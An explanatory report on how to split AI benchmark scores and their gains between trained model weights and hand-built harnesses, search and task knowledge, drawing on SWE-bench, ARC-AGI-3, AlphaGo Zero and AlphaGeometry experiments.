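# Attributing AI capability gains to learned versus hand-engineered components

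## What produces an AI capability score

A capability score sums up how well an AI system did on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers. On tests that involve doing things rather than answering questions, a model, which is a trained network, cannot produce a score alone. It also needs ordinary software around it, tools, computing power and a good deal of human preparation. Newspapers and AI companies still usually attach the score to the model's name. Attributing a capability gain means working out how much of a score, or of a rise in a score, comes from the part that learned and how much from the parts that people built.

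The model is the trained network. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. A training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output falls from what the developers want, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so the model uses the same weights for every new task. The software around the model is called the harness, though many researchers say "scaffold". It supplies the prompt (the text the model starts from), tools, memory, retries and rules for stopping.

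The model is a learned component because its behaviour comes from training on data, while a typical harness is engineered because programmers specified what it does. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, as the pair A = ⟨M, H⟩, model and harness. It lists six functions of the harness: turning raw signals into usable input, choosing what goes into the prompt, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work and checking it.

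### One software task, from prompt to grade

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a hypothetical example in which an agent has to fix a program that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. People have already done a lot of the work before the agent starts, by noticing and describing the fault and writing tests that a correct fix must pass.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from this sort of existing human work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The agent gets the issue report, which averages 195 words, and the codebase, which averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average.

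The harness first builds the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the prompt contains in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, a description of each tool, the permissions that apply, and the current folder, followed by the user's request. Some of the general instructions are specific to one model, so swapping the model in Codex also changes part of the harness, which makes it harder to isolate the model's effect.

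Next, software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens, and software converts them back into text. This step, called inference, is the only one in the loop that uses the model's weights. The output is either a closing message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that searches the code for the password check.

At this point nothing has happened to the code. The harness still has to run the command. The tool, here the computer's command line, returns the search results, and the harness adds them to the prompt and calls the model again. Later rounds might include an edit to the file and a test run.

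*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) covers 8,649 runs of three models in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small harness that acts only through the command line. The average run took 36.6 steps. The prompt grows with every step, and each model has a context window, which limits how much text one call can involve, so the harness also has to manage memory. Past a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. In an early version of this feature, the harness prompted the model to write the summary, which makes that part of memory partly engineered and partly learned.

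A run ends when the model produces a closing message or the harness cuts it off. In the mini-swe-agent runs, the experimenters set the limit at 75 steps. Of the 3,068 failed runs, 2,075 submitted a wrong fix and 820, more than a quarter, reached the limit. The other 173 submitted nothing, produced something the grader could not evaluate, or ended with connection errors. Some of the 820 would probably have failed even with more steps, and the figures do not show how many would have succeeded with 150. The score therefore measures how the models perform within 75 steps.

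The grader, a separate program from the harness, then applies the fix to a clean copy of the code and runs the tests. In the password case, these check that the program now rejects an empty password and a missing one. A SWE-bench task has about 121 tests on average, of which about 9 failed before the human fix, and the agent's fix must pass every test in the task. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and no valid fix at all therefore count as the same failure. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks that pass.

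Graders pass some bad solutions and fail some good ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review fixes that the automatic grader had passed, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them into the real code. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that a pass also doesn't show whether the agent worked methodically or found the answer by trial and error.

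Benchmark tests can also reject working fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had already checked. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about one in six of all 500, had tests that reject functionally correct solutions. Improving a system's learned or hand-engineered components does not fix those tests.

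### Computing power and repeated attempts

Two systems with identical weights and nearly identical harnesses can still differ in inference compute, the computation a trained system uses when it runs. Many models have a setting for this, often called "reasoning effort", which can fail unnoticed. The research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS through several hosting companies and found that one of them, Amazon Bedrock, did not pass the setting on correctly, so all three effort levels performed the same. The interface can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one.

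Search uses inference compute to generate many candidate moves, programs or proofs, compare them, and pick one. If an agent solves a task on 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. Anthropic uses the same 75% rate to show that the chance of succeeding on all three is only about 42%. The weights are the same in all of these cases. To achieve the 98% rate, however, the system must recognise a correct solution among the three attempts, so the selector that does this is another component to credit.

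### Taking a part away

An ablation removes one part of a system and runs the test again to find out what that part contributes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, by analogy with the removal of parts of an organism in biology. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), which also traces the term to Newell, observes that it now covers a wide range of experiments meant to show an improvement. Researchers often run them to justify a module they have already added. An "ablation study" listed in a paper is therefore weak evidence until the reader checks what the researchers removed.

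In the original SWE-bench paper from 2023, Claude 2 was the best model in the main test, solving 1.96% of tasks when a standard search program chose which files to put in the prompt. It solved 4.8% when the researchers instead supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9% when they also hid everything in those files except the edited lines and 15 lines either side. The score tripled with no change to the weights, and part of the rise came from removing material. Nobody could use this set-up in practice, since it depends on knowing the answer, but it shows how much the choice of input can contribute to a low score.

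### Level, change and spread

People who ask how much of a result comes from the model may be asking what a particular score depends on (level), why a score rose from one system to the next (change), or why the systems on a leaderboard differ (spread).

The numbers below are invented. They show the percentage of tasks that two models solved in each of two harnesses. An experiment that runs every model in every harness has a crossed design.

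| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 40 |
| Newer model | 20 | 80 |

Restoring the older model lowers the level, the 80 in the corner, to 40, and restoring the plain harness lowers it to 20. With no model, the harness has nothing to run, so the score is presumably zero, but that does not make the model responsible for all 80 points. The score depends heavily on both parts, and a statement like "the model is 60% of it" has no clear meaning until someone specifies what would replace the model.

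Now suppose the developer had previously announced the score of 40, from the older model in the rich harness. That system is the baseline, the simpler or older system used to measure a gain. Both announcements use the same harness, so the new model accounts for the whole 40-point gain. But the size of that gain depends on the harness, because in the plain harness the new model adds only 10 points.

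Across all four systems, the two harnesses average 15 and 60, and the two models average 25 and 50. The harness accounts for about 70% of the variance in scores, the model for about 22%, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 8%. These percentages and the two announcements answer different questions, so a reader who saw only the percentages could correctly conclude that the harness mattered most, while a reader who saw only the announcements could correctly conclude that learning did.

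The baseline can also make the question about change much harder to answer. If the earlier announcement had reported the score of 10, both parts would have changed, and the rise would be 70 points. The model would account for 10 of those points if it were upgraded first and 40 if it were upgraded second. This is called an interaction, where the effect of one part depends on which other parts are present. Measuring the four scores more precisely would not remove it.

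Claims about AI capability scores often don't specify whether they explain the level of a score or the spread between scores. Epoch AI, reviewing SWE-bench Verified (the 500-task subset that OpenAI later audited), concluded that the harness determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do. This is close to a truism about the level of a score, but whether it holds for the spread depends on which models are on the leaderboard. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moves the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. That is easily enough to reorder frontier models a few points apart. The harness may well be the smaller factor across models released a year apart, since Anthropic reports that scores on this benchmark rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year. But better harnesses may have produced some of that rise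 too.

Scores have risen even faster recently on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. Those two percentages alone are not enough to credit the models for the gain, as OpenAI's wording does, because the harness, the step limit or the inference compute may also have changed.

One remedy is to hold the harness fixed. SWE-bench's full leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so its maintainers also run every model in mini-swe-agent, which provides only a command line. This allows a much cleaner comparison of models, but the harness itself still changes, which can shift a trend line even without a new model. Version 1 of mini-swe-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses formal tool calls, and the maintainers warn that results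 from the two are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has a similar note about a significant harness upgrade in February 2026.

### Why the source of a gain matters

People usually distinguish learned gains from engineered ones to forecast what a model will be able to do. If a gain comes from learning, it may carry over to untested tasks, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, and more training may extend it. If it comes from engineering, somebody may have to rebuild it for each new kind of task. Anthropic designed a harness with separate planner, generator and evaluator agents for coding sessions that last several hours, and reports that harness design has a substantial effect on such work. A company that wanted a similar gain in contract review could not assume that the same division of labour would suit that task.

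This presumption is reasonable, but it can be wrong about either kind of gain. A learned gain may come from remembering the test's answers, which doesn't help on new problems. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because of contamination, the presence of benchmark problems and their solutions in the training data. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for signs of this in 2023 by splitting their tasks by date. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, and most other models showed a similarly small gap. That was reassuring about those models, but not about models trained after the benchmark became famous.

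Engineered gains sometimes transfer. Mini-swe-agent, for example, is a short hand-written loop that runs every model in SWE-bench's comparison. The line between learned and engineered gains also shifts over time. Harnesses used to supply planning, tool use and error recovery, but Guo and colleagues describe developers training these into the weights. Other researchers let programs search for better harnesses. A forecaster therefore has to test the presumption for each gain, by running the new model on problems written after its training ended and the new harness on a kind of work its designers did not have in mind.

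## Sorting a system's parts into learned and engineered

Anyone planning such a test first needs to know what is in the system. "Model" and "harness" are too coarse as categories, because one harness can contain a command line, a search algorithm and a page of advice about the task, and some of these carry over to new tasks better than others.

A good way to make an inventory is to follow one task from start to grade and write down everything that affects the result. Whatever exists when the task starts counts as a part. Whatever the system produces afterwards counts as an output of those parts. Then ask three questions about each part:

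- Did training set its behaviour, or did somebody write it?
- Does it contain knowledge of the task?
- Would it work on a new task without more human effort?

A part that gets a mixed answer is best split up. For example, a prompt may describe the tools in one paragraph and explain how to win in the next.

The answers sort the parts into four classes. Learned weights got their behaviour from training. General computation covers procedures that people wrote but contain nothing specific to the task, such as search, or sampling several answers and keeping one. Human knowledge of the task covers rules, strategies, hand-picked features and the way people set up the problem. The interface determines what the model can see, remember and do. It includes the model's tools, memory and context window handling.

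The line between task knowledge and interface is easiest to see in three harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own harness with several others, including WorldModeler and Schema. WorldModeler has a prompt of about 600 lines, with instructions to write a Python simulator of each game and keep it up to date. In Schema, the model checks its simulator against past boards and plans by breadth-first search, which tries all one-move sequences, then all two-move sequences, and so on. These instructions are human knowledge of the task, because a person had worked out that simulating the games is a good way to beat them.

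PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long. Its main addition is a log of every action and the board that followed, which the model can search with ordinary tools. The log belongs to the interface because it gives the model information but no instructions for using it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1%, PRO-LONG 41.2%, and PRO-LONG's agent without the log 24.0%. This suggests that WorldModeler's 600 lines of instructions added fairly little to what the model did once it had the log, though the comparison is not a clean ablation, since WorldModeler also uses images and helper agents and has only one run per game.

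### The dispute over search

People disagree most about where search belongs. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, groups it with learning. He argues that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the domain. He takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily. He wants to keep people's own ideas about things like space, objects and symmetries out of AI systems.

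Sutton's chess example shows why pairing search with learning needs care. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and Sutton writes that learning did not play a big role in it. Search is a general method, but people wrote the program's search by hand, so classifying it as learned because it is general would wrongly credit learning with Kasparov's defeat.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) separates what a system starts with from what it learns from experience. He was responding to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, had started "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Marcus writes cognition as f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate representations, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would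 be very small.

AlphaGo Zero fails this test on all three counts. Its programmers gave it the rules and the board. They also built in Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves and countermoves by sampling; convolutional layers, which let a network recognise a pattern anywhere on the board; and a sampling method that exploits the symmetry of Go boards under rotation and reflection. AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi, kept the tree search and the built-in rules. DeepMind left out the symmetry method for chess, where it would presumably have hurt performance, and Marcus points out that this choice also drew on human knowledge.

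Sutton's essay does not go through AlphaGo Zero part by part, so the middle column below applies his general principle.

| Part of AlphaGo Zero | By Sutton's principle | In Marcus's account |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights from self-play | General method | From experience |
| Monte Carlo tree search | General method | Innate |
| Convolutional layers | Unclear | Innate |
| Sampling of rotated and reflected boards | Human knowledge | Innate |
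| Rules and board | Human knowledge | Innate |

Convolution is hard to classify under Sutton's principle because he lists symmetries among the things not to build in, but also mentions convolution, without objection, as one of the few notions that modern vision networks still use. One of the five parts is learned on Marcus's account, and two or three are general on Sutton's principle, depending on how convolution is classified. Neither count measures a share of the credit, since splitting a row would change it.

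Marcus also argues that the built-in parts made AlphaGo stronger. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no game rules, game-specific representations or tree search, and he suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go and it failed. He may well be right, but he is guessing about an unpublished experiment. Running AlphaGo Zero without its tree search would provide much better evidence.

Whether to group search with the learned or the engineered parts depends on the question. For a forecast about another board game, it makes sense to group search with learning, as Sutton does, because DeepMind reused tree search for chess and shogi once programmers had supplied the new rules. If the question is whether the program learned to play at that level, search belongs with the engineered parts, where Marcus puts it, because nobody trained the search procedure. Putting general computation such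 as search in a separate class lets readers count it either way.

The same dispute came back in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose best ARC-AGI-3 scores were 62.7% in one official harness and 99.9% in another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that Astra made up a compact notation during the games and kept notes in it. One note recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and another listed planned changes to those mechanisms in order. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had promoted for nearly a decade. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, that little is known about how the system works, and that his view is very tentative.

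Astra's notes are good evidence that symbolic models are useful for this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence for building such models in by hand, which is what matters for an inventory. As far as ARC Prize's description shows, Astra chose the notation itself, and a supporter of Sutton could quote his essay, where he says he wants "AI agents that can discover like we can". This is also consistent with some of what Marcus wrote in 2018, since he thought that people probably learn to do tree search rather than being born with it. A part can be symbolic without being engineered, and vice versa.

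### Code written by models

The three questions assume that people write code and training sets weights. But models now write a good deal of the code that surrounds them, and code that they use during a task.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could execute its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for navigation, then one each for combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize gives no score for this set-up and warns that the results reflect the model and its tools together. Fox and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 do something similar in a game where the player moves two blocks through a maze. The model wrote a simulator unasked and ran a breadth-first search over the positions of both blocks, which found routes of more than 50 actions. The model scored 100% in all five runs, compared with 34.2% for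 the agent without the log.

These solvers contain a lot of task knowledge that no human put there. They also did not exist when the game began, so by the cut-off rule they are outputs, and the credit goes to whatever produced them. One of Fox and colleagues' ablations supports this treatment. After every call to the model, they deleted all the files the agent had written, and the average score hardly changed, from 41.2% to 40.7%. The agent did need a way to write and run code. It scored 23.1% with only file reading, 27.2% with text search added, and 38.3% with Python as well. The solvers therefore came from the weights and the interface together.

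The cut-off is less clear when a system keeps records between attempts. Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is final, and let the agent play the same starting set-up five times while keeping its log. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five attempts averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log, although the log made only a modest difference on the first attempt. By the fifth attempt, the log held experience from the four earlier ones, so its contents were learned in the ordinary sense, even though no weights had changed. The simplest approach is to treat the five attempts as one run, which makes those contents an output again. A report that scores the fifth attempt alone should list the log's contents as a part of the system.

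A harness that a model writes before the test starts is harder to sort. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had a coding agent repeatedly propose better harnesses using the code, scores and full records of earlier ones. They applied this to TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The best harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it was developed from.

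That is a small margin, about one and a half tasks, and the researchers searched and measured on the same 89 tasks. They checked the code for leaked answers, but a harness can be tailored to a benchmark without containing its answers. The leaderboard also lists ForgeCode, a hand-built harness, at 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. So the result is decent evidence that a model can extend a strong harness, but poor evidence that models now write better harnesses than people do.

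The new code adds about 80 lines to Terminus-KIRA. The agent's first six proposals changed parts such as the prompt and the rules for finishing, and all six lowered the score. The seventh ran one command before the first call to the model, listing the installed programming languages, the package managers and the files in the working folder, and put the result in the prompt. This saves the model a few steps of looking around. This change contains nothing specific to any one task, so judged by its content, it is part of the interface.

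The origin of the 80 lines is harder to classify. If a learned component is one whose behaviour came from data or experience, they qualify, because the search selected them by test scores. Marcus would probably object. In 2018 he rejected the idea that evolution is a slow form of learning, because "learning" would then cover any change over time. He saw evolution instead as a way of building prior knowledge into a machine. People also did a lot of the work in Meta-Harness. They supplied the starting harness and a written guide for the agent, and Lee and colleagues found that improving this guide affected the search more than changing the number of rounds did.

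Their harness for olympiad mathematics shows the difficulty more clearly. It uses keywords to sort each problem into geometry, combinatorics, number theory or everything else, and each group has its own rule for choosing solved examples to show the model. A model wrote these rules, but they would count as human knowledge of the task if a person had written them. The harness raised average accuracy across five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. A standard text search without the subject rules reached 37.5%, so the model-written rules account for the last 1.3 points.

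An inventory should therefore record who wrote a part separately from what the part contains. The entry for the 80 lines might read "interface, written by a model in a search that people set up". This matters for forecasts because a harness written by a model may still take work to replace when the task changes. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five models improve deliberately simple harnesses on four benchmarks and scored the results on tasks that the models had not seen. On questions about office documents, the best average result works out at about 78%, up from 34%, and beat the best of five existing harnesses, which scored 73%. On command-line tasks, the best average result was only about 45%, while an existing harness scored 61% with no changes. The new harnesses kept only part of their gains when run with other models.

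### Engineering inside the weights

Weights can also reflect a lot of engineering. Marcus points out that people choose a network's number of layers, its learning rule and its training examples, but rarely list these choices as built-in structure. Outsiders usually can't divide the entry for weights any further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to work across pre-training (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment, but doesn't give enough detail to tell how much each contributed.

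Training data from a hand-written program is a clear example. AlphaZero learned from games it generated itself, but it needed programmers to supply the rules. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry prover, learned from proofs produced by a hand-written deduction engine. In both cases the weights are learned, but the generator should get its own line under human knowledge of the task, even if it plays no part at test time. Otherwise the answer to the third question will be wrong, because the weights look as if they need no further human effort, even though a similar system for another subject would need somebody to write another generator.

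When developers train a model inside the harness it will later use, the weights may adapt to that harness's tools and formats. The model still counts as learned and the harness as interface, but the fit between them is an interaction that can't be assigned to either one alone. An experimenter who swaps in an unfamiliar harness will therefore see a drop in performance that comes partly from the mismatch.

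There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. Ursekar and colleagues ran each of their five models in its maker's own coding harness and in two shared ones. The maker's harness had the best average rank for only one model, Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 did best in opencode, one of the shared harnesses. This is only weak evidence, because a model may not have trained in its maker's harness and the task was to improve other harnesses. Still, if the effect were large, the maker's harness should have ranked best for more than one model.

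Step-by-step reasoning has moved from general computation to the learned class. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more mathematics problems if the prompt included worked solutions or told the model to think step by step. That instruction was engineered, but it fits best under general computation because it worked for almost any task and made the model compute more before answering. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way without being told, so in current models the habit is in the weights. Users still control the reasoning-effort setting, which for Astra runs from "none" to "max" and is also general computation.

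Differences in prompting can distort a comparison over time. If an evaluator runs a 2022 model without an instruction to reason and a 2026 model that reasons by default, they will credit training with a gain that one sentence in the older model's prompt could have partly produced. The evaluator should use the best prompt known for the older model, as part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do.

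Game simulators may also be shifting from engineered to learned, since WorldModeler and Schema prescribe them, while GPT-5.5 writes them unprompted in PRO-LONG. It is too early to be sure. Fox and colleagues note that two of their models were released after ARC-AGI-3, so those models' training data may have included the games or advice about them.

### An inventory of GPT-5.5 in PRO-LONG

The system that scored 41.2% on ARC-AGI-3 is worth describing in full because Fox and colleagues describe it in detail and removed several of its parts one at a time. It runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

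| Part | Who or what set it | Knowledge of the games | Ready for a new task? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's weights | Training | Possibly some | Yes | Learned weights |
| Reasoning effort, set to "high" | Researchers | None | Yes | General computation |
| Prompt of about 30 lines | Researchers | A little | After some rewriting | Task knowledge and interface |
| Boards as text, one character per cell | Researchers | The grid format | Only for grids | Interface |
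| Complete log of actions and boards | Researchers | Levels and scores | After small changes | Interface |
| File reading, text search, Python | Programmers | None | Yes | Interface |
| Shortening of long histories | Programmers | None | Yes | Interface |
| Simulators and route searches | The model, during play | A lot | The model writes new ones | Output |

The table has no row for repeated runs because the 41.2% score is an average over five runs of each game. Taking the best run of each game raises the score to 60.1%. A table for that score would need a row for repeated attempts, under general computation, and another for whatever selects the best run. Here the researchers selected it after seeing the scores, so no part of the system did.

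Most rows are uncontroversial. Anyone would class the log as engineered, and removing it lowered the score by 17 points. The prompt row is partly a matter of convention, because telling a player that a game has levels could count as task knowledge or as a description of the interface. The weights row is also partly a matter of convention, because it doesn't show the choices made by the people who designed the network and its training.

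How the route searches are classified is most likely to change a headline. Under Sutton's principle, breadth-first search would count as a general method regardless of who wrote the code. Marcus considers the tree search in AlphaZero innate because programmers put it there, so by his reasoning a similar algorithm that GPT-5.5 wrote for itself should count as acquired. Under the cut-off rule, the credit goes to the weights and the interface. A claim that learning produced the 41.2% should state which of these conventions it uses, and should still not subtract anything from the log.

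## Replacing the learned part with a simple substitute

An inventory lists the learned parts of a system but doesn't show how much they contribute. Switching the network off to measure its contribution can exaggerate its value. If the network makes suggestions, removing it leaves the system with none, so the drop in score combines the value of having any suggestions with the added value of learned suggestions.

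A substitution test separates the network's contribution from that of the hand-engineered components. The experimenter replaces the network with a simple method, leaves the rest of the system unchanged, and reruns the benchmark. Substituting random output shows whether the network's choices carried any useful information, while using hand-written rules or a classical algorithm shows whether people could have reached the same score without training.

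The substitute needs either the same number of attempts as the network or the same running time. The choice matters because generating random numbers takes almost no time, while running a network takes time and hardware. Giving both the same number of attempts tests whether the network makes better suggestions. If they get the same running time instead, the comparison tests whether those suggestions are good enough to justify the extra computation. The substitute also needs comparable tuning, which is harder to check because researchers have more incentive to improve their own method than the one it has to beat.

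### How AlphaGeometry works

Olympiad geometry is a good case because several groups have tried to do without the same network, AlphaGeometry's small language model. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines this model with a hand-written symbolic engine.

The engine starts from the facts in the problem and derives everything it can. One part applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other part turns equalities between angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and solves them together. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d.

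The engine cannot add anything to the diagram, but many olympiad proofs need a point that is not in the problem statement. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, we can add the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles are equal. When the engine in AlphaGeometry gets stuck, the network proposes an auxiliary point like D and the engine runs again on the larger diagram, for up to 16 rounds. A beam search keeps the 512 most promising sequences of points and samples 32 continuations of each.

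The network learned from the engine's output. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. If a proof needed a point that the theorem did not mention, that point became a training example of an auxiliary construction. This produced 100 million distinct theorems, about 9 million of which had proofs that used auxiliary points. They trained the network on the whole set and then fine-tuned it on those 9 million.

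The benchmark, IMO-AG-30 (usually shortened to IMO-30), consists of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000. People translated them into the engine's language, which can express about three quarters of the IMO's geometry problems. Trinh and colleagues ran the following versions:

| System | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Full engine, rules and algebra | 14 |
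| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| Engine with the network, without the first stage of training | 21 |
| Engine with the network, without fine-tuning | 23 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The network adds 11 solved problems compared with no suggestions, but only 7 compared with hand-written heuristics. The algebra, which is engineered, also adds 7. Trinh and colleagues gave the heuristics 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computation. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with much less computation, using a beam of 8 instead of 512.

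In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) argue that the engine matters more than the network. They cite a larger set of 231 problems, on which AlphaGeometry's lead over the heuristics falls from about 23 percentage points to 6.5. But the heuristics solve all but 18 of those problems (92.2%), which leaves little room for a bigger lead. AlphaGeometry fails on 3. These results are good evidence that most of the problems don't need the network, but they are poor evidence that it adds little on the rest.

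### Solving the same problems without the network

The non-learned baselines in the original comparison were too weak. One of them was Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that rewrites a geometry problem as polynomial equations and checks algebraically whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop with a five-minute limit and solved 15, 14 of them in less than five seconds each. They could not enter 4 of the 30 problems because their software lacked the necessary constructions.

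Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method in parallel with AlphaGeometry's engine, stopping when either one found a proof. This combination has no learned component and solved 21 problems. Running Wu's method in parallel with the full AlphaGeometry solved 27. Wu's method isn't strictly a substitute for the learned part, because it never suggests a point, but the result shows that the best non-learned score was at least 21 rather than 18. Unlike AlphaGeometry, Wu's method doesn't produce proofs that people can read, so the two are interchangeable only if the score is all that matters.

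Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the network with random auxiliary points. Using these and their own version of the engine, they solved 25 problems, the same number AlphaGeometry had reported. Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28 and runs entirely on ordinary processors (CPUs), without the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run neural networks.

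HAGeo uses a simple idea from human practice to choose which points to add to a diagram. It computes coordinates for the whole diagram and looks for points that lie on more lines or circles than expected, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle. It then picks at random among these candidates, adds points over six rounds, and reruns the engine, up to 4,096 times per problem. The heuristics in the original comparison were much more rigid, adding a particular point only when the diagram matched a fixed template.

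Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, for the first problem of the 2020 olympiad, is wrong. Its ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it, so they count AlphaGeometry as solving 24. Since the engine carries out all the deductions, the mistake is presumably in the hand-written code and not in anything the network learned.

### Whether random points really match the network

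Duan and colleagues changed the engine as well as the source of the points, so their result does not show that AlphaGeometry's network was no better than chance. On the same machine, their engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's. It can also treat two differently defined points as the same point, a useful olympiad technique that AlphaGeometry's engine does not allow.

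The number of attempts is an unlikely explanation for the random result, because 4,096 is well below what AlphaGeometry's original search used. The new engine may explain it, though, since extra points make a diagram larger and a slow engine may not finish with it in time. The missing experiment is a crossed design, with random points and the trained network each running on both engines. The published scores on the 30 problems fill only some of the cells:

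| Engine | Alone | With random or rule-based points | With points from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 18 (rules) | 25 |
| HAGeo | 15 | 25 (random), 28 (rules) | No figure |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | No figure | 28 to 30 |
| Euclidea | 16 | No figure | 17 (general models), 22 (trained for the task) |

No engine has scores for both random points and a trained network. Alone, all four engines solve about half the problems, even though AlphaGeometry2's engine is more than 300 times faster than the original. Speed therefore helps little until something supplies points for the engine to use.

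The last row comes from *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which kept the engine and beam search fixed and changed the model that suggests points. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were not trained for this task, raised the score from 16 to 17. A model trained on 100,000 examples raised it to 22. This is decent evidence that training for the task helps when the engine stays the same. Random points might have helped on this engine too, and testing them would have taken little compute.

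The benchmark is another reason for caution, because it has only 30 problems and scores of 24 and 25 differ by a single proof. The problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards, averaging 2.85 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 7, according to user ratings that Duan and colleagues collected. They built a set of 409 problems with an average difficulty of 3.47, and ran AlphaGeometry, random points and HAGeo on it. The random and HAGeo columns below use 2,048 attempts per problem, roughly the number of engine runs in the AlphaGeometry column.

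| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Random points beat AlphaGeometry on the easier problems and tie with it from difficulty 4 upwards, where a good choice of points should matter most. But AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage here. Duan and colleagues cut its beam from 512 to 16 to fit it onto a 64-core machine, and they stopped every engine run after 60 seconds. Its engine averaged 43 seconds on the easier benchmark, so the limit probably cut off many runs on the hard problems. Since AlphaGeometry tied with random points there despite a much slower engine, its network may well be suggesting better points.

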